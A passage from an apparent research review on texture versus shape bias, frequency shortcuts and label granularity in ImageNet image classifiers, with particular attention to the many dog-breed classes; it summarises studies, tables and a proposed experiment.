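The two tests can both be right because suppression measures whether the network needs a cue, while cue conflict measures which cue has more influence when two cues indicate different classes. Suppose a network can recognize a zebra from either its stripes or its outline. Removing the stripes then has little effect, since the outline remains. But if the stripes have more weight in the network's score, the network will still classify a horse painted with stripes as a zebra.

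### Textures in ordinary photographs

In *Err on the Side of Texture*, Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024) looked for texture bias in real photographs rather than altered images. They showed a network pictures of 56 kinds of texture and recorded which object classes it predicted. They then assigned a texture to each ImageNet photograph and found that accuracy differed by up to 66% between photographs with the usual texture of their class and those without it. They also examined ImageNet-A, a collection of ordinary photographs that networks misclassify with high confidence. Over 90% of these had a texture other than the dominant one for their true class.

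These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem because the method for assigning textures is partly circular. A photograph counts as having a honeycomb texture if the network's output for it resembles its output for honeycomb textures. The method will therefore tend to assign a lizard that the network mistakes for a honeycomb a texture that doesn't match lizards, whatever caused the mistake. People who chose among four textures agreed with the method on 61% of pictures, compared with 25% expected from guessing, so the method does pick up real textures. But the 90% figure can't show that those textures caused the errors.

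### Do breeds depend on texture?

The most direct evidence about dogs comes from *Robust Contrastive Learning Using Negative Samples with Diminished Semantics* (Ge, Mishra and colleagues, 2021). The study used contrastive learning, which first trains a network without labels to produce similar features for two altered versions of the same picture and dissimilar features for different pictures. A simple classifier then learns to predict the labels from these features.

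To make the network rely more on shape, the researchers cut patches from each picture and tiled them in random order. A jumbled picture of a dog keeps its fur and colours but not its outline. They penalized the network for giving the original and jumbled pictures similar features. Increasing the penalty's weight, $\alpha$, steadily raised the shape bias in the cue-conflict test.

They trained these networks on 100 ImageNet classes and scored the dog pictures with a strict score, which required the exact breed, and a looser one, which accepted any breed of dog. The table compares ordinary contrastive training with training under a strong penalty ($\alpha = 3$) and also gives the accuracy on all 100 classes.

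| What counts as correct | Ordinary | Strong push towards shape | Relative rise in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact breed | 72.9% | 67.6% | 20% |
| Any breed of dog | 97.8% | 97.7% | 5% |
| The exact class, all 100 classes | 77.9% | 75.6% | 10% |

Errors on breeds rose from 27.1% to 32.4%, an increase of about a fifth, while errors on "any dog" rose from 2.2% to 2.3%, an increase of about a twentieth. In percentage points, the loss on breeds is 53 times the loss on "any dog", but that greatly overstates the contrast because the network made few mistakes on the easier task to begin with. The published scores are rounded, so the true relative increase for "any dog" could be anywhere from zero to 9%. If the subset contained 20 breeds with 50 test pictures each, a tenth of a point would be a single picture.

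The gap remaining after this correction is roughly fourfold and could be as small as twofold. In the comparison with all 100 classes, which avoids the ceiling, errors on breeds rose about twice as fast as errors overall. The first step of the argument therefore has reasonable support.

However, the loss of texture may not explain the result for breeds. The patches were 16 to 72 pixels wide in pictures 224 pixels wide, so a patch could easily contain an eye or the tip of an ear. The penalty discouraged the network from using any such detail, as well as colour. Ge and colleagues show that recognizing breeds depends on local detail, which includes the local shapes that mattered so much in Burgert and colleagues' tests.

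The strong penalty also made the training task harder in general, and the network became worse at matching two versions of the same picture. A network with poorer features will probably lose fine distinctions before coarse ones. With a milder penalty ($\alpha = 2$), shape bias still rose and accuracy on the 100 classes went up from 77.9% to 79.4%, so some of the network's reliance on local detail was evidently unnecessary.

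Most importantly, the experiment tests causation in the opposite direction to the argument. The researchers changed the network's preference for texture and measured the effect on the dog classes, but the argument requires that training on the dog classes changed the preference.

### How much of the pressure comes from dogs?

A rough calculation shows what the second step needs. Suppose texture lowers the loss by $\Delta_{\text{dog}}$ on the average dog picture and by $\Delta_{\text{other}}$ on the average picture of anything else. With dogs at 12% of the data, the total saving is

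$$0.12\,\Delta_{\text{dog}} + 0.88\,\Delta_{\text{other}}$$

Dog pictures account for more than half of the total benefit from texture only if texture helps more than seven times as much on a dog picture as on another picture.

Learning to tell dog breeds apart can reduce a network's loss by an unusually large amount per picture. A network that can recognize a dog but has to guess among 120 breeds has a loss of $\ln 120$, about 4.8, on each dog picture. For a family of eight classes, the loss is $\ln 8$, about 2.1. Since networks learn superclasses first, breeds could make up a disproportionate share of the remaining loss for a while. But the loss per picture is only about twice as large for dogs, and the success of BagNets indicates that local patterns help with most other classes too. Ge and colleagues found several classes, including dishrag and plaque, that a ResNet-50 could often recognize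 from texture alone. Dogs probably make texture more useful without being the main reason it is useful.

### Same dogs, different bias

If the later steps are right, the breed labels should make a network more texture-biased. Hermann and colleagues tested this by training networks on ImageNet pictures with objectives that don't use the labels. They then froze the layers that extract features and trained the remaining layers on the ordinary ImageNet classes, so that they could run the cue-conflict test on the networks.

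The results don't fit the prediction well. A ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR, a label-free method, had a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for ordinary training. But SimCLR also alters the training pictures more heavily. A network trained with labels and the same alterations had a shape bias of 40.4%, so the network that had learned from the breed labels was slightly less texture-biased. Another label-free method, which learned to match altered copies of the same picture, scored only 14.4%.

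Networks can thus learn texture-biased features without breed labels. The test doesn't entirely rule out that the dogs contribute to texture bias, because all these networks were still trained on the dog pictures, and their final layers still had to learn the breeds.

Data augmentation, the way researchers alter the training pictures, had a much larger effect than the objective or the network design. Ordinary training uses random crops as small as 8% of a picture. Such a crop often loses an object's outline but keeps its texture. Using central crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. The effects of other changes added up, as shown in the next table, where each row keeps the changes above it.

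| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| + stronger alterations | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| + longer training | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The ratio isn't misleading here, because the share of answers that named the shape more than tripled, from 11.7% to 38.3%. All seven networks learned the same 1,000 classes, including the same dog breeds, so a class list full of dogs is compatible with anything from a strong texture bias to a moderate shape bias. The final network's accuracy was 5.5 points lower. If most of that loss was on breeds, it would support the first step of the argument, but the published averages don't separate breeds from other classes.

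Hermann and colleagues also showed that convolutional networks can learn shape. They trained networks on large letters made up of small copies of another letter, and the networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. A simple classifier using the features of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 could identify the shape in cue-conflict pictures 66.2% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. The network had kept a good deal of shape information while learning to recognize dogs' coats, but its later layers gave that information less weight.

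More recent work also changes the bias through training. According to *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), training that imitates the development of human vision brought shape bias close to human levels on a small and a large version of another dataset, ecoset. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) still finds that standard networks rely mostly on texture on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, but that guidance from language shifts them towards shape.

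Training on other datasets can also produce a texture bias. Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on Open Images, a separate large collection, and found a bias qualitatively similar to that of a network of the same design trained on ImageNet. This counts against any explanation that depends on ImageNet's particular selection of dogs, but it isn't decisive, because Open Images could have its own groups of classes that differ mainly in texture, and the two datasets differ in many other ways.

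### Frequency shortcuts

Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients of light to fine stripes, and each pattern has a frequency. Some networks can recognize a class from only a small set of these patterns, which is called a frequency shortcut. Frequency shortcuts are unrelated to frequency bias, the tendency to predict common labels.

Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, developed a way to find such sets of frequencies in networks trained on ImageNet-1k. For each class, they sampled many combinations of frequencies and kept the ones that gave the network the lowest loss. They then searched within those for smaller combinations, until about 5% of the frequencies remained. They showed the network test images containing only that 5% and measured how often it classified them correctly. The useful frequencies mostly corresponded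 to textures.

The most extreme class was "window screen". A ResNet-18 recognized 66% of the full pictures but 94% of the filtered ones, possibly because filtering makes many pictures look like a mesh. These percentages include only pictures that belong to the class, so they don't show whether the network would also call a filtered teapot a window screen.

A network can learn strong frequency shortcuts without overrepresented or semantically related classes. Wang and colleagues also examined a network trained on ten ImageNet classes, only one of which was a dog. From the filtered pictures, it recognized 98% of the Siamese cats, 90% of the oxen and 88% of the airliners, but only 26% of the golden retrievers. This result doesn't show whether overrepresentation or closeness in meaning makes shortcuts more likely.

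Whether these patterns help depends on how the test images differ from the training images. Classes with frequency shortcuts had higher accuracy than other classes on newly collected photographs, pictures with noise or blur, and pictures with tiny changes designed to mislead the network, all of which mostly preserve texture. They did worse than other classes on cartoons, paintings and toys, where much of the texture is missing, and lost their advantage on sketches.

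These comparisons are between classes, and classes with distinctive patterns may simply be easier to recognize. Differences between networks suggest that using such patterns isn't harmful in itself. A transformer called CCT showed the most frequency shortcuts of the four networks tested, but its accuracy on corrupted pictures was 57.7%, compared with 48.9% for a ResNet-50 that was almost equally accurate on ordinary pictures. Wang and colleagues suggest that CCT used the simple patterns in addition to other features.

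### When texture is a core feature

A mesh is a large part of what makes something a window screen, so a network that recognizes window screens by their mesh isn't necessarily doing anything wrong. In *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2020) offer a useful test of whether a cue is essential, which is whether the label should change when the cue does. A frog in a desert is still a frog, so a swamp background is incidental. They count a frog's skin pattern and shape among the essential cues, but they also describe local texture as a shortcut that image classifiers use in place of shape. These claims are consistent only if texture is a core feature for some distinctions and incidental for others.

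Kim and colleagues' replacement for the cue-conflict test uses ten categories that people recognize mainly by shape, such as clock and hourglass, and ten that people recognize mainly by texture, such as strawberry and brain coral. Each picture shows only the relevant cue, and the network can give any of its usual answers. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1k correctly identified 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures on average. In the older cue-conflict pictures, with all answers allowed, they had named the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21% of the time. Kim and colleagues selected categories and pictures that networks could recognize, so these scores don't describe ImageNet as a whole, but they show that the same networks can use shape where it defines the class.

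The coat is a core feature for telling dog breeds apart. A person deciding whether a dog is a Chesapeake Bay retriever would look at its coat too. The same fur detector becomes a shortcut if it makes the network label a fur-covered chair as a dog. Training on breeds would be harmful if the network carried its reliance on texture over to distinctions where texture isn't a legitimate cue.

That transfer is the part of the argument that has not been tested directly. Feature sharing is plausible because networks learn widely shared properties early, but none of these experiments compared otherwise identical training runs with and without the breeds. Hermann and colleagues changed the objective and the alterations but kept the dog breeds, while the comparison with Open Images changed the whole dataset. A direct test would replace the breeds with the same number of equally large classes that differ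 in shape, keep everything else the same, and measure whether the network still classifies chairs and bottles by texture.

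## What happens when the set of classes is changed

Researchers have replaced ImageNet's classes, merged them, removed some, and relabeled the same images. These experiments come closest to a causal test of how the set of classes affects a network. But most measured accuracy or similarity to human vision, and few measured which cues the network relied on.

### Everyday categories instead of breeds

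In *An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning yields better models* (2021), Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues introduced ecoset, a dataset of over 1.5 million pictures in 565 everyday categories. They scored English nouns by how often they occur in American film and television subtitles and how concrete people judge them to be, giving the two measures equal weight. From the 3,500 highest-scoring nouns, they kept those that name things at the level people normally use, such as "dog" rather than "terrier" or "animal". They also left out parts such as "wheel", merged synonyms, and required at least 700 pictures per category. Ecoset therefore has a single class for dogs. It also has classes for man, woman and child, which ImageNet-1k lacks.

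The researchers trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and vNet, ten times each on every dataset. vNet has ten layers and imitates how areas of the human visual system take in progressively larger parts of a scene. To compare the networks with people, the researchers measured how differently a network responded to each pair of pictures and correlated these differences with the same measurements from brain scans of five people who viewed 1,200 scenes and 15 people who viewed 92 objects. They also used the judgements of 16 people who had arranged the 92 objects by similarity.

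Networks trained on ecoset predicted the human data better. The table gives the largest gains in the final layers, in percentage points of the variation a model could be expected to explain.

| Human data | AlexNet | vNet |
|---|---|---|
| Brain scans, 1,200 scenes | 13 | 17 |
| Brain scans, 92 objects | 12 | 9 |
| Similarity judgements | 6.8 | 5.7 |

Mehrer and colleagues call the benefits modest but consistent. They also ran a control with vNet in which both datasets had 565 classes of matching sizes, and the advantage remained, so the number of classes and pictures does not explain it. But they picked the 565 ImageNet classes at random, so about 68 would have been dog breeds, and the dogs remain one of several possible explanations.

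Ecoset also added people, used broader categories and shared only 12.7% of its pictures with ImageNet-1k. The improvement was larger for people and animals than for inanimate objects, even though living things make up a smaller share of ecoset (19%) than of ImageNet-1k (39%). That could be because ecoset has no long list of breeds, or because it has classes for people. The share of units in AlexNet's deepest layer that responded more to faces than to places rose from 9.3% to 12.2%, which fits the second explanation.

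How specific the labels are may matter by itself. *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels* (Peterson, Soulos and colleagues, 2018) compared training on narrow labels with training on everyday ones such as "dog". According to the summary in *Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations* (Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan, 2021), everyday labels led to features that better predicted human similarity judgements, even when the network had learned the narrow labels first.

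Neither result is evidence about shortcuts, because a network could match human judgments of how similar cows and horses are and still fail to recognize a cow without grass.

### Fine and coarse labels on the same pictures

Changing the labels while keeping the pictures avoids most of ecoset's complications. In *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of networks that differed only in their labels and final layer. In one task, one network learned the labels "dog" and "cat", and the other learned five breeds of dog and five kinds of cat. The researchers then scored both on telling dogs from cats, so calling a Chihuahua a basset counted as correct.

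| Task | Number of fine labels | Accuracy with coarse labels | Accuracy with fine labels | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or vehicle (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 98.42% | 99.20% | 49% |
| Fruit or vegetable (ImageNet) | 17 | 89.65% | 93.15% | 34% |
| Dog or cat (ImageNet) | 10 | 92.68% | 94.67% | 27% |
| Ten groups of animals (CIFAR-100) | 50 | 81.42% | 83.44% | 11% |
| All 20 groups (CIFAR-100) | 100 | 85.04% | 85.05% | 0% |

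In the first three tasks, networks trained with fine labels on 40% of the pictures did better than networks trained with coarse labels on all of them. Pirovano describes a similar result from medicine in *How Data Organization Shapes Neural Network Learning*. A network that sorted skin lesions into three broad groups was 69.4% accurate when trained on only those groups and 72.1% accurate when trained on 757 specific diseases.

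These results are the strongest case that related classes can help. Chen and colleagues argue that fine labels encourage a network to learn more features, and the loss function shows how this could work. Let $p_{\text{dog}}$ be the sum of the probabilities of all the breeds. For a picture of a greyhound, the loss with fine labels is

$$-\log p_{\text{greyhound}} = -\log p_{\text{dog}} - \log \frac{p_{\text{greyhound}}}{p_{\text{dog}}}$$

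The first term is the loss the network would have with coarse labels, and the second is the penalty for confusing breeds. Suppose the network recognizes dogs by the sofas they lie on, and for a picture of a greyhound it gives "greyhound" a probability of 0.60 and the other breeds a total of 0.39. The coarse loss is 0.01, so a network with coarse labels would learn almost nothing more from this picture. Fine labels add a loss of 0.50, which the network can reduce only by finding something that distinguishes greyhounds from other breeds.

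The second term rewards any feature that separates the breeds, whether it is part of the dog's anatomy or a background that happens to go with one breed. The first term still rewards the sofa. Even when the network learns a core feature, that feature may be a local detail such as the coat, which Ge and colleagues found to matter more for recognizing breeds than for recognizing dogs.

The experiments can't show whether fine labels prevented shortcuts, because the test pictures came from the same datasets as the training pictures, and a shortcut such as a sofa would have worked equally well on both. Fine labels also raised accuracy on the training pictures, from 94.1% to 95.3% for dogs and cats, so part of the benefit came from the networks fitting the training data better.

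### When fine labels don't help

In *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2025) asked when fine labels fail. They mention that fine labels might prevent shortcuts, but they didn't test this. In their main experiments, they divided eight classes of small pictures into two groups of four and trained simple networks on either the eight classes (fine labels) or the two groups (coarse labels). Fine labels gave better accuracy on the groups when there were few training pictures, and coarse labels did when there were many. With more pictures, the small networks trained on fine labels also began to misclassify training examples, presumably because they lacked the capacity for the harder task.

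The way the researchers grouped the classes also mattered. Fine labels consistently helped when the task was to separate cats and trucks from dogs and cars, but never when it was to separate cats and dogs from cars and trucks. Telling a cat from a dog is necessary for the first task, but it is extra work in the second because both belong to the same group. Pirovano and colleagues call this extra work boundary redundancy.

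Researchers tested the idea on artificial data in which redundancy can be measured. Points lay on concentric circles that alternated between two groups, A and B. When each circle was its own fine class, the fine and coarse tasks required the same boundaries, and fine labels never made accuracy worse. The researchers then mixed the fine classes within each group, so that a circle might have 70% of its points in one class and 30% in another. The benefit of fine labels shrank as the mixing increased.

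Chen and colleagues found that training on breeds clearly helped for dogs and cats. The reasoning above would predict little benefit, since the differences between dog breeds are mostly irrelevant to separating dogs from other animals. Network size may explain the difference between the two studies' results. Chen and colleagues used networks with 0.7 million to 36.5 million weights, whereas the network that Pirovano and colleagues trained on handwritten Japanese characters had about 8,000. The larger networks could probably learn the breeds without getting worse at the broader distinction.

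Using a larger network doesn't remove the effect of grouping, however. Pirovano and colleagues also tested three convolutional networks, including AlexNet, and fine labels helped all three more when the groups mixed animals with vehicles. In AlexNet, the trend with network size and data partly reversed, and they could not explain why. The results therefore don't show how much 120 breed labels help or hurt a large network trained on all of ImageNet.

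### Two levels of labels and shape bias

Ahn and colleagues came closer to testing which cues a network uses. They trained networks of the same design on ImageNet pictures of 30 everyday categories, which belonged to ten broader groups such as mammals, vehicles and tools. One network learned only the 30 categories and another only the ten groups. Two more learned both, one starting with the groups and the other with the categories.

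The researchers then gave each network a cue-conflict test. When the networks had to identify the everyday category, shape bias was 59% in the one that had learned the broader groups first and 55% in the one that had learned the everyday categories first. Neither network trained on a single level favoured shape. None of the four networks favoured shape when they had to identify the broader group.

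The best network's lead over each of the two single-level networks was statistically almost the same (z = 9.32 and 9.29), so dividing ten groups into 30 categories seems to have changed shape bias very little by itself. The benefit came from training on both levels, which may have involved more training overall. Hermann and colleagues had already seen shape bias rise with longer training, so any extra training could account for some of the difference.

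Kim and colleagues found that cue-conflict scores become less reliable when the test includes categories without a distinctive shape or texture. Boats and cars, for example, both have metal surfaces, so a metal texture doesn't distinguish them. Ahn and colleagues' categories, which included vehicles, tools and kitchen appliances, could have this problem. They also contained no dog breeds and no overrepresented group, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of either in ImageNet.

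### Labels for both shape and texture

In *Shape Prior is Not All You Need*, Chung and Park (2022) tried to balance shape and texture by redesigning the labels. They added a copy of every CIFAR-10 picture repainted in an artistic style, then labelled the combined set in three ways. Shape labels identified only the object (10 classes), and texture labels identified only whether the picture was natural or repainted (2 classes). Their own scheme, granular labelling, identified both, so "natural truck" and "artistic truck" were separate classes (20 classes).

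Here too, granular labels improved accuracy on a coarser task, naming the object, even though the researchers counted "artistic truck" as correct for a natural truck. Across three painting styles, accuracy rose from 77.5% to 78.4%, from 78.5% to 78.6%, and from 69.9% to 73.4%.

The evidence on bias is less convincing. Chung and Park measured bias by pairing each picture with one of similar shape and another of similar texture, then calculating how similar the network's features were within each pair. The table gives the shape score, then the texture score.

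| Labels | Mosaic Realism | Rococo | Neoplasticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.17 / 0.96 | 1.00 / 0.85 | 0.05 / 0.95 |
| Texture | 0.35 / 0.46 | 0.06 / 0.75 | 0.53 / 0.66 |
| Both (granular) | 0.56 / 0.28 | 0.24 / 0.63 | 0.62 / 0.82 |

Chung and Park conclude that granular labels balance shape and texture, but of the three sets of labels, granular labels never produced the smallest gap between the shape and texture scores. With granular labels, the network favoured shape for one painting style and texture for the other two. More strangely, shape labels produced a very high texture score for two of the styles, even though painting style did not help predict those labels.

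Chung and Park's measure may be flawed. It ignores the sign of the agreement, so features that vary in opposite directions count as much as features that vary together. It also conflicts with an older measure on Stanford Cars, a dataset of closely related car models. Their measure gave 0.005 for shape and 0.79 for texture, while the older one gave 1,496 for shape and 552 for texture. We therefore can't use these scores to tell whether training on similar classes leads to texture bias.

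The researchers also tested how well the networks flagged pictures from unfamiliar datasets. Granular labels worked best in all six comparisons with repainted pictures, but shape labels worked better in four of the six comparisons with ordinary pictures. Chung and Park suspect that granular labels made the network fit its training pictures too closely.

The artificial data also limit the experiment. Every object appeared equally often in both styles, so texture was never correlated with the object, whereas in ImageNet fur goes with some classes and metal with others. Relabelling real pictures by texture would also be difficult, because pictures of one kind of animal don't come in matching sets with and without fur.

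### Removing and merging ImageNet's classes

Other researchers changed ImageNet itself, trained a network on it, and then gave the network a new task. In this approach, called transfer learning, a network first learns general features from a large dataset (pre-training) and then adjusts them on a smaller one (fine-tuning).

In *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016) tested the common belief that learning hard distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, improves a network's features. They used WordNet to merge ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 127 broad ones, pre-trained AlexNet on the same images with the new labels, and fine-tuned it to detect objects and recognize scenes.

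| Pre-training | Finding objects (average precision) | Recognizing scenes (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 classes | 58.3 | 52.2% |
| 127 merged classes | 55.5 | 48.7% |
| None | 41.3 | 35.7% |

Merging the 1,000 classes into 127 kept about four-fifths of the benefit of pre-training. Networks pre-trained on 918 or 753 merged classes did slightly better than those pre-trained on all 1,000 at recognizing scenes and human actions. A network pre-trained on only the 771 classes that didn't overlap with the object-finding task did nearly as well on that task as one pre-trained on all 1,000.

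Huh and colleagues also tested whether the network trained on 127 merged classes had still learned fine distinctions. They used its features to classify each picture by its nearest neighbours. Accuracy on the original fine classes was only about 15% lower than with features trained on those classes. A network can therefore learn much of what separates a schnauzer from other dogs without seeing the label "schnauzer", and merging the breeds would not erase those features.

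More recently, Iyer, Rolnick and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to recognize 5,388 kinds of animal from the nature photography site iNaturalist (*ImageNet Misrepresents Biodiversity, But Does It Matter For Pretraining?*). Pre-training on ImageNet improved accuracy about equally for all the major groups of animals, which suggests that the many dog and cat classes did not give the network features specialized for mammals. Pre-training on only the 398 animal classes worked about as well as pre-training on the 602 other classes, and better than pre-training on an equal number of those other classes.

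### Testing on unfamiliar cameras

Those experiments measured accuracy on data similar to the fine-tuning data. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested networks on pictures from wildlife cameras at new sites, where Beery and colleagues had earlier seen recognition fail. They fine-tuned the networks on 129,809 camera pictures of 182 species and measured effective robustness, which is how much better a network does at new sites than its performance at familiar sites would predict. This measure is useful because a network that does better at every site may still depend on the scenery just as much.

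Pre-training on ImageNet's full 1,000 classes gave the most robustness. Merging them into 232 classes reduced it slightly, and merging further to 85 or 37 made no difference. Robustness dropped noticeably at 17 classes, but even networks pre-trained with five classes were much more robust than networks with no pre-training. Since the pictures stayed the same, this is good evidence that fine-grained labels give some protection against a change of location. The number of pictures mattered more, however.

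The researchers also pre-trained separate networks on ImageNet's animal classes and on its object classes, with around 600,000 pictures each. Dogs make up about 30% of the animal classes and none of the object classes, a much larger difference than removing the dog breeds from ImageNet-1k would make. The two kinds of network had roughly the same effective robustness. Having many dog classes therefore didn't make networks noticeably more dependent on familiar locations, at least after fine-tuning.

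Ramanujan and colleagues trained networks on 16 superclasses and drew the pictures for each from 4, 8 or 12 of its original classes, keeping the total number of pictures constant. Robustness didn't change. The networks never had to tell the original classes apart, so this experiment tested the effect of variety within a label.

As in Beery and colleagues' experiment, the sites differ in more than scenery, so these results don't show which cue a network used. Fine-tuning on so many pictures could also have replaced the cues the network relied on after pre-training.

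### An experiment that would test shortcuts directly

No published experiment seems to have removed or merged ImageNet's dog breeds and then measured reliance on a known cue. Researchers could run one by planting a cue in classes unrelated to dogs. For example, they could choose 50 object classes and add a small mark to 95% of the training pictures in each, with a different mark for each class. At test time, they would give each picture the mark of another class. A larger drop in accuracy compared with unmarked pictures would mean the network relied more on the marks.

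Researchers could train one network on all 1,000 classes and another on the same pictures with every dog breed labelled "dog". Comparing how much each network relies on the marks would show whether learning to tell breeds apart protects against the shortcut or makes it worse.

Merging 120 classes also creates one very large class, which could affect training regardless of what it contains. To control for this, the researchers would replace the breeds with 120 classes that look nothing alike and repeat the comparison between separate labels and one shared label. If merging the breeds changed reliance on the marks more than merging the dissimilar classes did, the breeds' similarity would be the likely reason.

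To test overrepresentation separately from similarity, researchers could increase a family from 10 classes to 120 while keeping the total number of classes and pictures fixed. They could do this once with dog breeds and once with a family whose members look different from one another, such as tools. If reliance on the marks rose equally in both cases, the size of the family would matter even without close similarity. If it rose only with the breeds, the effect would depend on having both a large family and close similarity.

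## Biases that show up in model predictions

Until someone runs that experiment, much of the evidence has to come from existing models' answers. A wrong answer may result from a shortcut or frequency bias, but it may also occur because the question is hard, for example when two things look alike.

### Errors within a superclass

Many of the predictions counted as errors on ImageNet are reasonable labels for the picture. Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, asked five people whether a ResNet-101's label was relevant to each picture it had got wrong. All five agreed with the network on 39.76% of these pictures. Accepting any label that at least four people approved lowered the error rate from 22.69% to 9.47%. The true rate may lie between the two, because people tend to agree when asked a yes/no question, and few can tell a wrong breed from the right one.

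*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2023) presents a program that sorts errors by type and applies it to 962 models. The program first checks whether an answer names another object in the picture or an overlapping class, and does not count such answers as errors. An error is then classed as fine-grained if the answer belongs to the same superclass as a correct label. The researchers defined 161 superclasses by hand, grouping classes that an untrained person might confuse, such as French horn and cornet. An error is classed as a spurious correlation if the model names an absent object that often accompanies one in the picture. For example, one model answered "ski" for a picture of a ski mask and mountains with no skis in it.

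Fine-grained confusion accounted for up to 88% of the remaining errors on organisms, but up to 50% of the remaining errors on artefacts (human-made objects). Spurious correlations accounted for up to 15% of the errors on artefacts in the most accurate models, and a much smaller share of the errors on organisms.

The method produces part of this contrast between animals, which seem mainly hard to tell apart, and objects, which seem more prone to shortcuts. When an error fits several types, the program assigns the mildest, and it never counts confusion within a superclass as a spurious correlation. If a model calls a basset hound a bloodhound because of the sofa the dog is lying on, the error counts as fine-grained. The organism superclasses are also larger, averaging 9.8 classes against 5.3 for artefacts, so a wrong answer is more likely to fall in the same superclass as the correct one.

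A comparison with human experts shows that the fine-grained shares are fairly reliable, while the 15% figure is a rough estimate at best. A panel had explained 378 errors of one large model, and the program agreed with it on 192 of the 242 errors that the panel called fine-grained. Of the 52 errors that the panel attributed to spurious correlations, the program put only 7 in that category. It also put 24 errors there that the panel had explained differently.

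Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-X*, examined what is unusual about the pictures that models get wrong. Annotators compared each of the 50,000 validation pictures with three typical pictures of its class and noted differences in 16 factors, including pose, texture and subcategory (a different type or breed from the typical pictures). For each factor, the researchers calculated

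$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{1 - \text{accuracy on pictures with the factor}}{1 - \text{overall accuracy}}$$

A vision transformer with an overall accuracy of 84% had error rates 2.02 to 2.11 times its overall rate of 16% for texture, subcategory and objects hidden behind others, so it misclassified about a third of these pictures. Its errors on dogs were associated with breed differences and with several objects in one picture, but unusual poses caused few errors. Across about 2,200 models, the same few factors caused the most errors regardless of design or training data.

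This seems to reflect both difficult images and bad labels. The factors on which the models did worst were also those on which ImageNet's labels were least accurate. If a picture has the wrong breed label, annotators will probably mark it as a different subcategory, and a model that recognizes the real breed will count as wrong. The audit by Luccioni and Rolnick found that this kind of mislabelling is common among the wild animals. The typical pictures were those on which a ResNet-50 was most confident, so pictures that differ from them are likely to be harder for networks from the start.

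The same pattern appears when pictures are slightly altered to mislead a network. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) found that networks mostly mistook an altered picture of one breed for another breed. Some of this would happen by chance because the list has so many breeds, but most altered pictures of birds were also mistaken for other birds, even though there are far fewer bird classes.

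None of these results shows a bias towards predicting dogs. To test for one, researchers would have to measure how often a network labels images of other things, such as foxes or cushions, as dogs, and compare that with a network trained on fewer dog breeds.

### Skin colour and the class "basketball"

Stronger evidence of a shortcut comes from a class unrelated to breeds. Stock and Cisse examined how a ResNet-101 recognizes "basketball", a class whose pictures often include players. They changed each picture in tiny steps designed to mislead the network. The network recognized pictures most securely if they kept the right label after ten steps, and only barely if they lost it after one. They then counted the people in a selection of pictures from each group.

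| Basketball pictures | At least one Black person | At least one white person |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | 53% | About 55% |
| Securely recognized | About 78% | 44% |
| Barely recognized | About 20% | 90% |

The training pictures for the class "basketball" were almost evenly balanced by skin colour, but the examples the network scored as most typical were not. To check this, Stock and Cisse collected pairs of similar photographs from the internet in which the main visible difference was the skin colour of the people. The network labelled every photograph with a Black person "basketball" and gave the matching photographs other labels.

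Stock and Cisse tentatively explain the link between Black people and the label "basketball" by suggesting that Black people appear more often in this class than in the other classes. The link can arise even though the class itself is balanced, with a Black person in 53% of its pictures and a white person in 55%. For example, if 2% of the pictures in other classes showed a Black person and 15% showed a white person, seeing a Black person would multiply the odds of "basketball" by 26.5 ($0.53/0.02$), while seeing a white person would multiply them by only 3.7 ($0.55/0.15$). Stock and Cisse didn't measure these shares for the other classes, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

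The paired photographs are good evidence that the network relied on something correlated with skin colour. They don't isolate skin colour completely, because photographs of different people also differ in clothing, pose and background, and the researchers chose the pairs themselves. For one basketball picture, a map of the most influential regions highlighted the jersey as well as the player's skin.

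Similarly, the network very often wrongly applied the label "ping-pong ball" to pictures of Asian people dressed in red, and it often mistook street lamps against a blue sky for traffic lights.

Frequency bias can't explain the basketball result, since the label changed between similar pictures. The result requires only an attribute that is more common in one class than in the rest, not an overrepresented superclass. Closeness in meaning might add to the problem, though this is untested. ImageNet-1k has several classes of ball, and skin colour could help to separate them, much as gender separated similar professions in the biography experiment.

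### Caption counts instead of class counts

CLIP and similar models learn from pictures and captions collected from the web, without a fixed list of classes. Training gives each picture and its caption similar features. In zero-shot classification, researchers write a caption for every class, such as "a photo of a cucumber", and choose the class whose caption best matches the picture. Since there are no labelled examples to count, the nearest equivalent of class size is concept frequency, the number of training captions that mention a concept.

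Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, counted how often the ImageNet classes occur in several web datasets and found that some occur far more often than others. They expected models to do better on frequent classes, and measured how strongly a class's frequency correlated with accuracy and with how often a model predicted that class. Both correlations were weaker for CLIP than for ordinary classifiers trained on comparable data.

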